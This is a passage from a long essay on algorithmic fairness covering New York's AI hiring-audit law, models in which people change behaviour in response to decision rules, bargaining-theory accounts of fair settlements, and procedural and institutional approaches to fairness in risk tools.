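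The published audits look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found only 9 impact ratios below 0.80 among 386. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. This is consistent with employers hiding bad results but doesn't prove that they do.

Employers have a reason to hide their ratios, because publishing one below 0.80 may invite a federal case or a lawsuit. The city's fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in twenty chance of paying that, its expected fine for not publishing is about $27,000. The first federal settlement over a hiring algorithm, in a 2023 age discrimination case, was for $365,000. If publishing would raise the chance of a settlement that size by more than about 8 percentage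 points, illegally withholding the ratio has the lower expected cost.

Raising the fine would make hiding a covered tool more expensive, but it would also give employers more reason to declare their tools outside the law. In the regulation game, a builder that leaves gives up its product, whereas a New York employer can leave the law's scope and keep the software by giving the score a little less weight. One company did tell Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.

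The city also enforced the law weakly against employers that had accepted it. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

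The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could reveal how much weight employers give a score, which a published audit can't. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no change to the rules on hiring tools, so employers will probably keep deciding for themselves whether the law covers them.

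## Models in which the people judged change their behaviour

The people a system judges can change their behaviour in response to it, just as New York's employers could respond to Local Law 144 by changing how much weight they gave a score. A taxpayer who expects an audit may report more income, and a worker who thinks employers will ignore a qualification may not study for it. Such responses can change a group's base rate, which the impossibility theorems take as fixed. A rule that brought the groups' base rates together could therefore avoid the conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity.

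Economists have studied such responses since the 1970s. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, note that the theory of statistical discrimination often treats traits such as skill as investments that depend on the decision-maker. In one strand of that theory, two groups start out identical. If employers believe that few people in one group are qualified, they demand more proof from its members. Training then pays off less for them, so fewer of them train and the employers' belief comes true.

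### Why minimising crime can lead to equal error rates

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models a court that wants to minimise crime. Each person privately knows three amounts: the benefit *b* of committing a crime, the value *w* of their outside option (such as a legal job), and the loss *k* from being punished. The distribution of these amounts can differ between groups, perhaps because one group has fewer legal jobs. The court sees noisy evidence of whether each person committed a crime, and announces in advance what evidence will lead to punishment.

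A guilty person's chance of punishment is the detection rate, and an innocent person's is the false positive rate (FPR). A person commits the crime if

*b* − *k* × detection rate ≥ *w* − *k* × FPR,

which rearranges to

detection rate − FPR ≤ (*b* − *w*)/*k*.

The left side, which might be called the deterrence gap, is the extra chance of punishment that comes from committing the crime. Suppose a crime is worth 40 more to someone than their outside option, and punishment would lower their payoff by 100. They obey the law if the gap is above 0.40. A court that punishes 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people deters this person, since the gap is 0.60. If the court still punished 80% of guilty people but also 50% of innocent people, the gap would shrink to 0.30 and this person would commit the crime, because obeying the law would protect them too little from punishment.

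The court can set a separate rule for each group, so it minimises total crime by minimising crime in each group. A larger deterrence gap never increases crime, whatever people's circumstances, so the court should make the gap as large as it can. Punishing everyone who shows a particular piece of evidence changes the gap by

share of guilty people who show it − share of innocent people who show it.

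The court should therefore punish whenever guilty people are more likely than innocent people to produce the evidence it sees. This rule doesn't depend on how tempting crime is, even though that differs between the groups. If group membership doesn't affect the evidence that guilty people produce or the evidence that innocent people produce, the best threshold and the error rates are the same for both groups. Predictive parity generally fails, because the group with worse outside options commits more crime, so a punished person from that group is more likely to be guilty.

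For example, suppose that in both groups 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people produce strong evidence, and that 50% of people in A and 20% of people in B commit crimes under the court's rule.

| Evidence | Guilty people who show it | Innocent people who show it | Chance of guilt in A | Chance of guilt in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 20% | 6% |

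The court minimises crime by punishing everyone with strong evidence against them. This produces the same counts as Rule 2, with a deterrence gap of 0.60 in both groups. If the court punished only people with at least a 60% chance of guilt, it would punish those with strong evidence against them in A and nobody in B, so people in B would face no punishment for committing a crime. If it required only a 15% chance, it would punish everyone in A, who would then gain nothing by obeying the law. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate helps the court guess who is guilty, but individuals can't control that rate, so using it distorts their incentives.

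This supports error-rate balance only if the court cares only about preventing crime. Under the rule, the court punishes anyone whose evidence is more typical of guilty people than of innocent people, however rare guilt is. If 2% of people committed crimes, about 92% of those punished in this example would be innocent. A court that also wanted to spare innocent people would have to weigh wrongful punishments against the crimes they prevent. The right balance would depend on how strongly each group responds, so the best thresholds could differ between groups.

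### When evidence or policing differs between groups

The result also depends on the assumption that the evidence doesn't vary by group. In the court example, the scores separate offenders from others better in B than in A. If the court used those scores as evidence of crimes that people had already committed, the deterrence gaps would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
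| Rule 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rule 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Rule 1 gives the largest possible gap in both groups, so it minimises crime even though it violates error-rate balance. Rule 2 wrongly flags more people in B than Rule 1 does, which gives people in that group less reason to obey the law.

Jung and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal. When the evidence is more informative about one group, requiring equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equal deterrence gaps leads to more crime than the best rule, and requiring equal deterrence gaps leads to the most. They suggest treating unequal error rates as a possible sign of a problem earlier in the process, such as poorer evidence about one group, and looking for such a problem before constraining the rule.

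Courts also see evidence only about people the police have checked. In an extension of the model, police officers divide a limited number of checks between the groups, and each officer wants as many checks as possible to end in punishment. If one group had more crime, every officer would prefer to check that group, which would deter its members. As long as the police check both groups, officers would keep shifting checks in this way until the crime rates were equal. The court's best rule still equalises error rates between the groups among people the police check.

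Predictive parity then holds among those people too, because their base rates and error rates are the same. But the police may check the groups at different rates. If they check 60% of A and 30% of B, and the court punishes 20% of the innocent people it sees, an innocent person's chance of punishment is 12% in A and 6% in B. An auditor with records only of the people checked would find that the system met both criteria.

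The officers' choices may also harm public safety. If the groups respond to checks in the same way, apart from a constant difference in temptation, the officers' division of checks leads to either the least or the most crime possible under the court's rule. It leads to the most if each additional check deters more people than the one before.

### Changing the stakes

Penn and Patty, who also studied envy-freeness, equalise base rates in another way in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. They let the institution choose the stakes as well as the rule. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as reporting income truthfully, and then receives a favourable or unfavourable decision based on a noisy score. Complying has a private cost *c*, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. The stakes *r* measure how much better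 the favourable decision is than the unfavourable one, and they can differ between groups. A person's utility is

(*r* if the decision is favourable) − (*c* if the person complies).

Let *T* be the chance that someone who complies gets the favourable decision, and *F* the chance for someone who doesn't. A person complies if *rT* − *c* is at least *rF*, so the compliance cut-off is

*c* ≤ *r* × (*T* − *F*).

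If *H*(*x*) is the share of a group with costs of *x* or less, the group's equilibrium base rate of compliance is

*H*(*r* × (*T* − *F*)).

*T* − *F* is again the deterrence gap. The new element, *r*, lets an institution change the base rate without changing the decision rule.

Penn and Patty add two criteria to error-rate balance and predictive parity. *Equal stakes* requires the same decision to have the same consequences in both groups. *Aligned incentives* requires that the system not lower compliance in either group below *H*(0), the level of compliance without any incentive.

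They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any two groups, a better-than-chance rule and a pair of stakes can be chosen so that error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives all hold. The proof constructs the rule and the stakes in two stages.

The first stage equalises the error rates, which depend on the rule and the evidence but not on how many people comply. Each group gets a cut-off score, and a lottery gives people above it a better chance of the favourable decision than people below it. The institution sets these chances so that *T* and *F* are the same in both groups. The construction fixes *F* at 50% because that is easy to work with. It would be a poor choice in practice, since half of those who break the rules would get the favourable decision. In the court example, Rule 2 already equalises the error rates, with *T* at 80% and *F* at 20%.

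In the second stage, the proof sets the stakes to zero for the group that complies more without incentives, and raises them for the other group until both comply at the same rate. The groups then have the same base rate and error rates, so their predictive values are also equal.

In the bargaining game, P wants error-rate balance and V wants predictive parity. Both could get their full payoff of 0.30 if the groups' base rates became equal under Rule 2, but the burden would fall on people who aren't players in the game. To bring offending in A down from 50% to B's 20%, the court might have to punish flagged people in A more heavily than flagged people in B.

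### Three pairs of groups

Three examples in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* show when unequal stakes are necessary. The costs of the two groups, X and Y, follow normal distributions. The stakes in this table assume Rule 2's gap of 0.60.

| | Costs in X | Costs in Y | Compliance without incentives | Stakes | Compliance in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | X 0, Y 1.67 | 50% in both |
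| Example 2 | Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | 3.33 for both | 84% in both |
| Example 3 | Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | X 50%, Y 84% | −3.33 for both | 16% in both |

In Example 1, complying is harder for Y across the whole distribution, so a smaller share of Y than of X complies at any given cut-off. If both groups had stakes of 1.67, 84% of X and 50% of Y would comply, and favourable decisions would be correct 95% of the time for X and 80% for Y. Predictive parity therefore requires higher stakes for Y, but X's stakes need not be zero. Stakes of 1.67 for X and 3.33 for Y would bring both groups to 84% compliance.

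In Example 2, X's costs are more spread out, and some people in X find complying harder than almost anyone in Y does. The two cost distributions cross at 2, since 84% of each group has costs below that. Equal stakes that put the cut-off at 2 satisfy all four criteria. In Example 3 the distributions cross at −2, so equal stakes can equalise compliance only by rewarding people who break the rules. Compliance falls to 16% in both groups, which violates aligned incentives.

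In general, all four criteria can hold if and only if the groups' cost distributions cross at a cost of zero or more. Penn and Patty stress that this isn't rare, because a small change in the costs usually moves the crossing without removing it. But the crossing also determines what the stakes must be. In Example 2, halving the stakes would leave compliance at 69% in X and 50% in Y, while raising them by half would lift it to 93% and 98%. An institution that wanted the penalty to fit the offence might need different stakes from those that satisfy all four criteria.

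When one group's costs are higher throughout, no common level of stakes works, so the groups must face different consequences for the same decision. Means-tested benefits already work this way, and few people object to them. Longer prison sentences for one racial group would be another example, and would almost certainly be unlawful in the United States. The model treats a larger reward and a heavier penalty as equivalent because only the difference between the consequences of the two decisions affects behaviour. But whether the stakes are raised through rewards or penalties may matter more to the people judged than any of the four criteria.

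Aligned incentives is also a weak safeguard, because it compares compliance with what it would be without incentives, rather than with what it is under the present system. If both groups in Example 1 start with stakes of 1.67, abolishing X's stakes cuts its compliance from 84% to 50%. Every criterion except equal stakes then holds, although X complies much less than before and Y complies no more.

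### Rewarding different skills

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask whether an employer can equalise two groups without paying them different wages. In their model, workers learn the hiring policy and then decide how much to improve their skills. One group either starts with lower skills or finds training more expensive.

If the employer judges everyone by a single interview score, requiring equal error rates doesn't close the skill gap between the groups. Interview results in this model depend only on whether a worker is productive, so equal error rates require the same hiring threshold for both groups. The same threshold doesn't give the disadvantaged group the additional incentive it needs to catch up. A lower or higher threshold for that group might close the gap, but the error rates would then differ.

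Somerstep and colleagues prove, however, that an employer can satisfy demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity at once when workers have many skills and the employer can weigh them differently for each group. The employer uses the weights on trainable skills to bring the groups' productivity together, and the weights on traits that people can't change to adjust the error rates without affecting anyone's training. The proof assumes normally distributed skills and a simple form of training cost, and it shows that many such policies meet all three criteria.

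Somerstep and colleagues describe this as reform without discrimination against the advantaged group, but that is true only of the group statistics. Two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances of being hired, because the weights depend on group membership. The employer must also know how each group will respond in the long run, once new workers have replaced the old ones, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

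### When people have to guess the rule

People can respond to a rule only as they understand it. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) assume that people never see the rule and estimate it from the features and scores of others in their own group. If nobody in a group has a degree, its members can't tell how much a degree would raise their score. In the model, they cautiously guess that it would add nothing, so they don't study for one. Two groups can therefore make different efforts even if they face the same rule and find it equally hard to change their features.

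The model also divides the choice of a fairness standard between two parties. An outside stakeholder, such as a regulator, decides which improvements are desirable and how to measure the difference in effort between groups. The decision-maker then chooses how large a difference to tolerate and picks the best rule within that limit. The measure can be one-sided, so a rule may encourage the disadvantaged group more but not less. The two parties don't bargain, because the stakeholder can't reject a tolerance that is too large.

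Efthymiou and colleagues applied the model to US census data, with education, occupation and type of employer as the desirable features. They divided people by age, country or level of education. Equalising effort reduced accuracy most when they divided people by education, and this loss also persisted longest as they loosened the limit. In that case, the groups differed in the features that the stakeholder wanted everyone to improve. The census data describe real people, but the model generated their responses from assumed costs and links between the features.

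### Fair statistics and low offers

Mistaken beliefs can also keep equally skilled people in a bad position. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, model a firm that makes a wage offer to a job candidate. The candidate's payoff is the offer minus 1, because they need a job, and the firm's payoff is 2 minus the offer, so an offer of 1.5 gives each 0.5.

Suppose both believe that other firms would pay this candidate only 0.5. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, for a payoff of −0.5, while the firm gets 1.5. Other firms might have paid 1.5, but neither side finds out, because the candidate never turns the offer down. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which the players' beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens. If both believed that other firms would pay 1.5, the firm could offer 1.5 in another equilibrium. Here the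 candidate's mistaken belief about their own disagreement point is enough to produce a bad deal.

Fish and Stark call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" when one player gets zero or less even though another equilibrium would give both players a positive payoff. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that equality is mainly about people relating as equals, rather than how a society divides goods. In their view, the firm treats the candidate with poor prospects as a lesser person than an equally qualified candidate whom everyone believes to be in demand.

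They prove that a hiring policy can be blatantly unfair and still satisfy demographic parity, error-rate balance or counterfactual fairness. The simplest such policy is to make everyone the same low offer. The proof is easy, as they acknowledge, because these criteria compare people with each other, so a firm can satisfy them by treating everyone equally badly. The definition of blatant unfairness also depends on where they set the model's zero point, which here reflects how badly a person needs the job. Even so, it covers a complaint that a job applicant could make after an audit had found no disparity.

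### Which behaviour can respond

All the models that equalise base rates require that people can change the predicted outcome. Penn and Patty name tax compliance, obedience to regulations and eligibility for benefits as suitable cases. They exclude past criminal records and medical diagnoses, which people can't change in response to a rule. In the diabetes example, a clinic can't equalise the groups' disease rates by attaching rewards to a diagnosis.

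Risk tools such as COMPAS also fit these models poorly because of when the judgement happens. In the models of Jung and colleagues and of Penn and Patty, a person acts first and the institution then judges the act, but COMPAS scores defendants before the period in which they might reoffend. Staying out of trouble afterwards doesn't undo the flag, so the gap between the two error rates gives a defendant no reason to do so. The prospect of a high score might discourage someone from committing a first offence, but that effect would be different and probably weaker. Smart Check would have been a better fit, since applicants choose how to fill in the form before the system judges it.

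People must also know roughly how the rule treats those who comply and those who don't. Few defendants or welfare applicants could estimate a tool's false positive rate, and estimating it is even harder when a company keeps its formula secret. If people don't notice a change in the error rates, the base rates will stay the same and the original theorems will apply. Severe penalties are easier to notice, so changing the stakes might affect behaviour more than changing the rule.

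Institutions have to measure behaviour correctly too. Suppose police catch a larger share of offenders in group A than in group B. A court that adjusted the stakes until the two groups' arrest rates were equal would leave A with a lower actual crime rate than B, and might punish people in A more heavily to do so.

### Evidence that would bear on the models

Jung and colleagues, Penn and Patty, and Somerstep and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the impossibility theorems depend on fixed base rates. They do not show that any real court, employer or tax office could make two groups' base rates equal.

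A tax office could test whether audit rules and penalties affect how truthfully people report their income by announcing different versions to randomly chosen groups of taxpayers. It would then need to audit a random sample of each group, with about 2,600 audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 80% to 83%. It should also ask people what they believed the rule was, to distinguish those who didn't care about a change from those who didn't know about it.

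The same experiment could show whether all four of Penn and Patty's criteria can be met together. If one group complies more when the stakes are low and the other complies more when they are high, with the same error rates in both groups, the cost distributions cross between those levels. If the same group complies more at every level tested, equal stakes within that range probably won't equalise the base rates.

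Existing policy changes might also provide some evidence. Patty and Penn describe Chicago's speed cameras, which in 2020 ticketed households in majority-Black ZIP codes at more than three times the rate of those in majority-white areas. In 2021 the city lowered the speed at which drivers get a ticket. Drivers choose their speed before a camera measures it, and the city could measure the speed of every passing car, not only those it tickets. Comparing speeds before and after the change would show whether drivers in different neighbourhoods responded equally to the same threshold and fines, although the pandemic's effect on traffic would complicate the comparison. The same fine may also matter more to a poor household because it takes a larger share of its income.

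## Whether a negotiated settlement is fair

Measures such as raising the stakes for one group or ticketing drivers at lower speeds burden particular people. A city could negotiate with them first, but they might agree only because refusing would leave them worse off. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such an agreement is fair.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, tried to settle a small moral dispute with bargaining theory. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and disturb each other. Each would most like to play alone, and would next prefer that only the other plays. Luke dislikes both playing at once more than silence, while Matthew dislikes silence more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and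 Ethics* (2021) gives these payoffs, where 0 is a player's worst result and 1 the best:

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite's answer was that out of every 43 evenings, Matthew should play on 26 and Luke on 17.

Braithwaite needed a way to compare the two men's payoffs. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite imagined each man in turn switching from his safest strategy to the one that most limits his neighbour, while the neighbour plays safe. He assumed that both men gain equally from this switch. With the payoffs in the table, this makes one unit of Matthew's payoff worth 1.2 units of Luke's.

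Braithwaite also assumed that both men would play every evening if they failed to agree, and his settlement gives them equal gains over that result. Luke gets 17 evenings to himself, which raises his average from 0 to 0.70. Matthew's average rises from 0.11 to 0.69, and this gain of 0.58 is also worth 0.70 in Luke's units.

Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that a geometrical argument about units would persuade two quarrelling musicians. The choice of fallback matters at least as much. If both men would sit in silence when talks failed, the same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, exactly the reverse. Luke's share of the evenings also depends on the bargaining solution:

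| Solution | Luke's share if the fallback is noise | Luke's share if the fallback is silence |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | 40% | 60% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |
| Nash | 7% | 31% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is clearly the best. A mediator who picks one is therefore making a moral judgement.

### Rawls's objection

A party has a *threat advantage* if failing to agree would hurt it less than the other side. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. He observed that trial by combat also determines whose claim wins, but that people adopt principles of justice to avoid deciding matters by force and cunning.

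Rawls changed Braithwaite's example to criticize his method. In Rawls's version, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew gets his best result without any agreement, so Luke has nothing to offer him. Under Braithwaite's method, it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. Rawls objected that the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point, because it takes people's preferences and circumstances as they are, however they came about.

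Rawls starts from the *original position*, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society, their talents or their tastes. He kept this view in later work. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as saying that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

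In the court example, someone who did not know which of the 2,000 defendants they would be would have a 9% chance of a wrong flag under Rule 1, 13% under Rule 2 and 14% under Rule 3. All three rules catch the same number of reoffenders, so this person would choose Rule 1, which meets neither error-rate balance nor predictive parity. Rawls wanted the parties to consider the worst position they might occupy, rather than their average chances. That rules out Rule 3 but not Rule 2, since people in A fare no worse under Rule 2 than under Rule 1. Rawls designed the original position for choosing a society's basic principles, so applying it to a single risk tool extends it beyond that purpose.

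Removing every bargaining advantage has drawbacks. No negotiation remains, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a single person could in principle make Rawls's choice alone. The stronger party may also refuse the result. Wage negotiations and commercial contracts routinely reflect bargaining power, and few people consider all of them unjust. If moral rules are meant to make everyone better off than they would be without an agreement, the rules may have to reflect what each party could get alone.

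### Gauthier's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a bargain can ground moral rules if it begins from a non-coercive position. Nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that person. The reason is partly practical, since someone who gives way only because of a threat has no reason to keep the bargain once the threat is gone.

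By this test, Matthew may not use noise as his fallback, because Luke would be better off with an empty flat next door. With two parties, Gauthier's bargaining solution is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Under that solution, Luke's share rises from 36% to 44% if the fallback is silence instead of noise.

Gauthier also argued that rational people would keep such bargains with others who are disposed to keep them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics doubt that people can reliably recognise this disposition. The doubt is reasonable for decision systems, since job seekers in New York could not tell which employers the hiring law covered.

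### People who cannot walk away

Defendants and welfare claimants are usually in a weaker position than Luke, who could at least annoy Matthew by playing the piano. A defendant cannot choose another court, and an applicant with rent to pay cannot wait months while a city negotiates. If Rule 3 is already in force in the court example, every solution that guarantees the vendor its disagreement point will keep that rule, no matter how disproportionately it wrongly flags people in A. Calling this result fair would be the kind of mistake Rawls described.

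Gauthier's test protects defendants more than welfare claimants. Detention makes a defendant worse off than if the court did not exist, so the court may not threaten detention to get defendants to accept its tool. But a claimant would receive no benefits if the city did not exist, so a city that withheld benefits until claimants accepted its algorithm would seem to pass the test.

Anyone who calls a settlement fair because the parties agreed to it must first defend the position from which they started, which models of bargaining take as given. It seems correct that people who meet the conditions for welfare have a legal right to it, and that negotiations should start from this right. In that case, the law supplies the fair starting point, and bargaining theory only works out what follows from it. The same holds for a defendant's right to liberty before trial.

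### Public reasons, appeal and revision

Philosophers can also look for fairness in how people reach a decision. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Pak-Hang Wong argues that choosing a fairness criterion is more a political task than a technical one. Since any choice favours some stakeholders over others, Wong appeals to the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

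Wong borrows a procedure from health care, where Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem. No country can pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about which ones to leave out. Daniels and Sabin proposed that patients should accept such a decision as legitimate if the process meets four conditions. Wong adapts them to algorithms:

- *Publicity.* The decision-makers publish the criterion they chose and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language which groups gain and which lose.
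- *Relevance.* The reasons are ones that fair-minded people looking for mutually acceptable terms would recognise as relevant.
- *Revision and appeals.* People can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- *Regulation.* A public authority enforces the other three conditions, including on private companies.

Northpointe partly met the publicity condition when it explained its choice of measure, although it did so only after ProPublica's criticism.

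In bargaining, a party with a strong enough fallback can refuse a proposal without giving reasons, but Wong's procedure requires it to justify the refusal to the people who would be worse off as a result. A vendor could defend predictive parity by arguing that a flag should mean the same thing to a judge whichever group the defendant belongs to, but not by pointing out that its product already meets that criterion. A vendor interested only in sales could make the same argument, though the others could test it against evidence, for example by asking whether the flags are equally reliable for each group.

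Wong also considers voting insufficient on its own. One research team based an algorithm on the features that online participants had voted to allow. Wong objects that this only adds up preferences, whereas people who exchange reasons can learn how a system harms others and change their minds. That may be too optimistic, since the members of one team in the EARN Fairness study took turns giving reasons and none of them changed their minds.

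After an honest exchange, the defence lawyer and the vendor may both have good reasons and still disagree, and somebody must then decide. Wong discusses the philosopher Gabriele Badano's stricter version of the relevance condition, which favours the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and does not let overall efficiency override the claims of the most vulnerable. This counts against Rule 3, because that rule burdens people in A who will not reoffend. But the condition doesn't determine how to weigh a defendant's complaint about a wrong flag against a neighbour's complaint about a burglary. Wong accepts that it cannot by itself settle competing claims, and leaves open how to organise the deliberation and whom to include.

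The procedure also rests on two assumptions that some stakeholders would reject. Wong assumes that all the competing interests are morally justifiable, which a philosopher who thinks fairness requires only calibration might deny. Wong also sets aside whether a particular use of algorithms is permissible at all, which was the main question for the Participation Council in Amsterdam.

### Is the dispute about the wrong thing?

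Some critics think the whole argument over criteria is misplaced. Narayanan calls it a category error to look for fairness in an algorithm's statistics, because he sees fairness as a property of the whole system that makes the decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates. The state would still be detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, using scores they could hardly challenge.

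Institutions can also create disparities that an audit of the tool would not reveal. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to the study Narayanan cites, the scores were no more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, while release rates within the same county rose by similar amounts for white and Black defendants. To narrow this gap, the state would have had to change how judges used the scores.

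Narayanan also raises a problem for bargaining models, though he doesn't present it as one. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, but discover how much they care about liberty or security by choosing between particular policies. If stakeholders are like this, a defence lawyer cannot say in advance how much each point of disparity matters, and a bargaining model needs this to define payoffs. In the credit study, ten of the 26 participants changed their ranking of features after working through the details. Negotiators might therefore do better to compare a few complete systems and their results than to state how much each criterion matters to them.

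Ben Green of the University of Michigan reaches a similar conclusion from his work as a data scientist. His book *Algorithmic Realism*, published in October 2026, proposes judging algorithms by their effects rather than by measures of accuracy or fairness. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green describes a project in Memphis to predict which properties needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions, and the web platform broke down soon after the team handed it over. His later research found that tools that score well on accuracy and fairness can fail because users misunderstand them or don't want the information.

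### Someone still bears the errors

Even a well-designed institution has to decide whom to detain, investigate or hire. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* stresses that the impossibility theorems apply to human judges too. An institution that goes back to having caseworkers make its predictions therefore still faces the conflict, though it may be harder to measure.

The institution also has to choose a threshold. In the court example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.06 flags another 560 people. Of these, 112 will reoffend and 448 will not, so the court wrongly flags four more people for each additional reoffender it catches. Better appeals and better-trained judges might correct some of the wrong flags, but someone would still have to decide whether four to one is acceptable.

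People disagree widely about such exchanges. Chouldechova's sources treat a missed reoffender as worse than a wrong flag, which favours a low threshold. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that supports a high one. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They also concluded that no existing tool can identify people with that level of risk.

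A court could also stop predicting. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend only on what people have done. If the court in the example ignored risk and released everyone, it would wrongly flag nobody in either group. But all 700 future reoffenders would be free, compared with 140 under Rule 1, and the harm would fall on their victims. Releasing everyone may still be the right choice, given what Stevenson and Mayson found about detention, but it is another way of distributing errors.

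Changing the consequence of a flag may do more. Mayson suggests treating high risk as a reason to offer support. If a flag under Rule 1 led to housing or treatment instead of detention, the 180 people wrongly flagged would receive help they didn't need. The more serious error would be to miss someone who needed help, and Rule 1 misses reoffenders equally often in both groups. The gap in false positive rates would remain, but defendants would have much less reason to object to it. The strongest point in favour of Narayanan's and Green's approach is that an institution can reduce the harm its errors do, even though it cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once.

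Green has argued for starting with social inequality, then identifying reforms, and only then considering whether an algorithm could help. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* replies that people will also disagree about what counts as a just reform, and must resolve that disagreement somewhere. A government can use the democratic process, but it is less clear how a private company should resolve it.

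Narayanan accepts much of this. He wants institutions to set explicit goals that the public can understand and that reflect a considered compromise between stakeholders. He thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, should settle questions such as how far Amazon should correct for residential segregation when it chooses where to offer fast delivery. He therefore moves the negotiation from the formula to the institution, where the parties still have unequal power. Defendants are a small and unpopular group, and they might fare no better in a public debate than in a private bargain.

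### Fairness as continuous management

A 2026 study in *MIS Quarterly* proposes that organisations stop looking for a final settlement. In Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), a co-author of the study, Jing Tian of Penn State, compares fairness to cybersecurity, which no company can deal with in a single inspection. Her example is a system that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. A physician may want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate may want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible. Tian considers all three goals legitimate and expects the conflict between them to return as laws and public attitudes change.

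The study's framework, FAIR (Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness), divides a system into the data, the model that makes predictions, and the rules that turn predictions into decisions, so that staff can find where a problem arises. AI agents watch for new disparities, then propose and test changes. People decide which disparities matter and approve the changes. A central team sets minimum standards for the whole organisation, with stricter human oversight where the stakes are higher.

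Continuous monitoring would have been useful in Amsterdam, where the bias reversed direction between the tests and the live pilot. It also gives the organisation a lot of discretion. If a hospital makes ten comparisons between groups every month and treats any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a warning, it should expect about six false alarms a year even if it treats every group equally. Staff therefore have to dismiss some warnings, and they may find it easiest to dismiss those that would be expensive to act on.

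In Tian's account, employees, users and other stakeholders give feedback, but the organisation decides what to do with it. The framework would largely meet Wong's requirement that decisions remain open to revision. To meet the requirement for appeals as well, a hospital would have to let the patient advocate challenge a dismissed warning before someone who doesn't report to the administrator.
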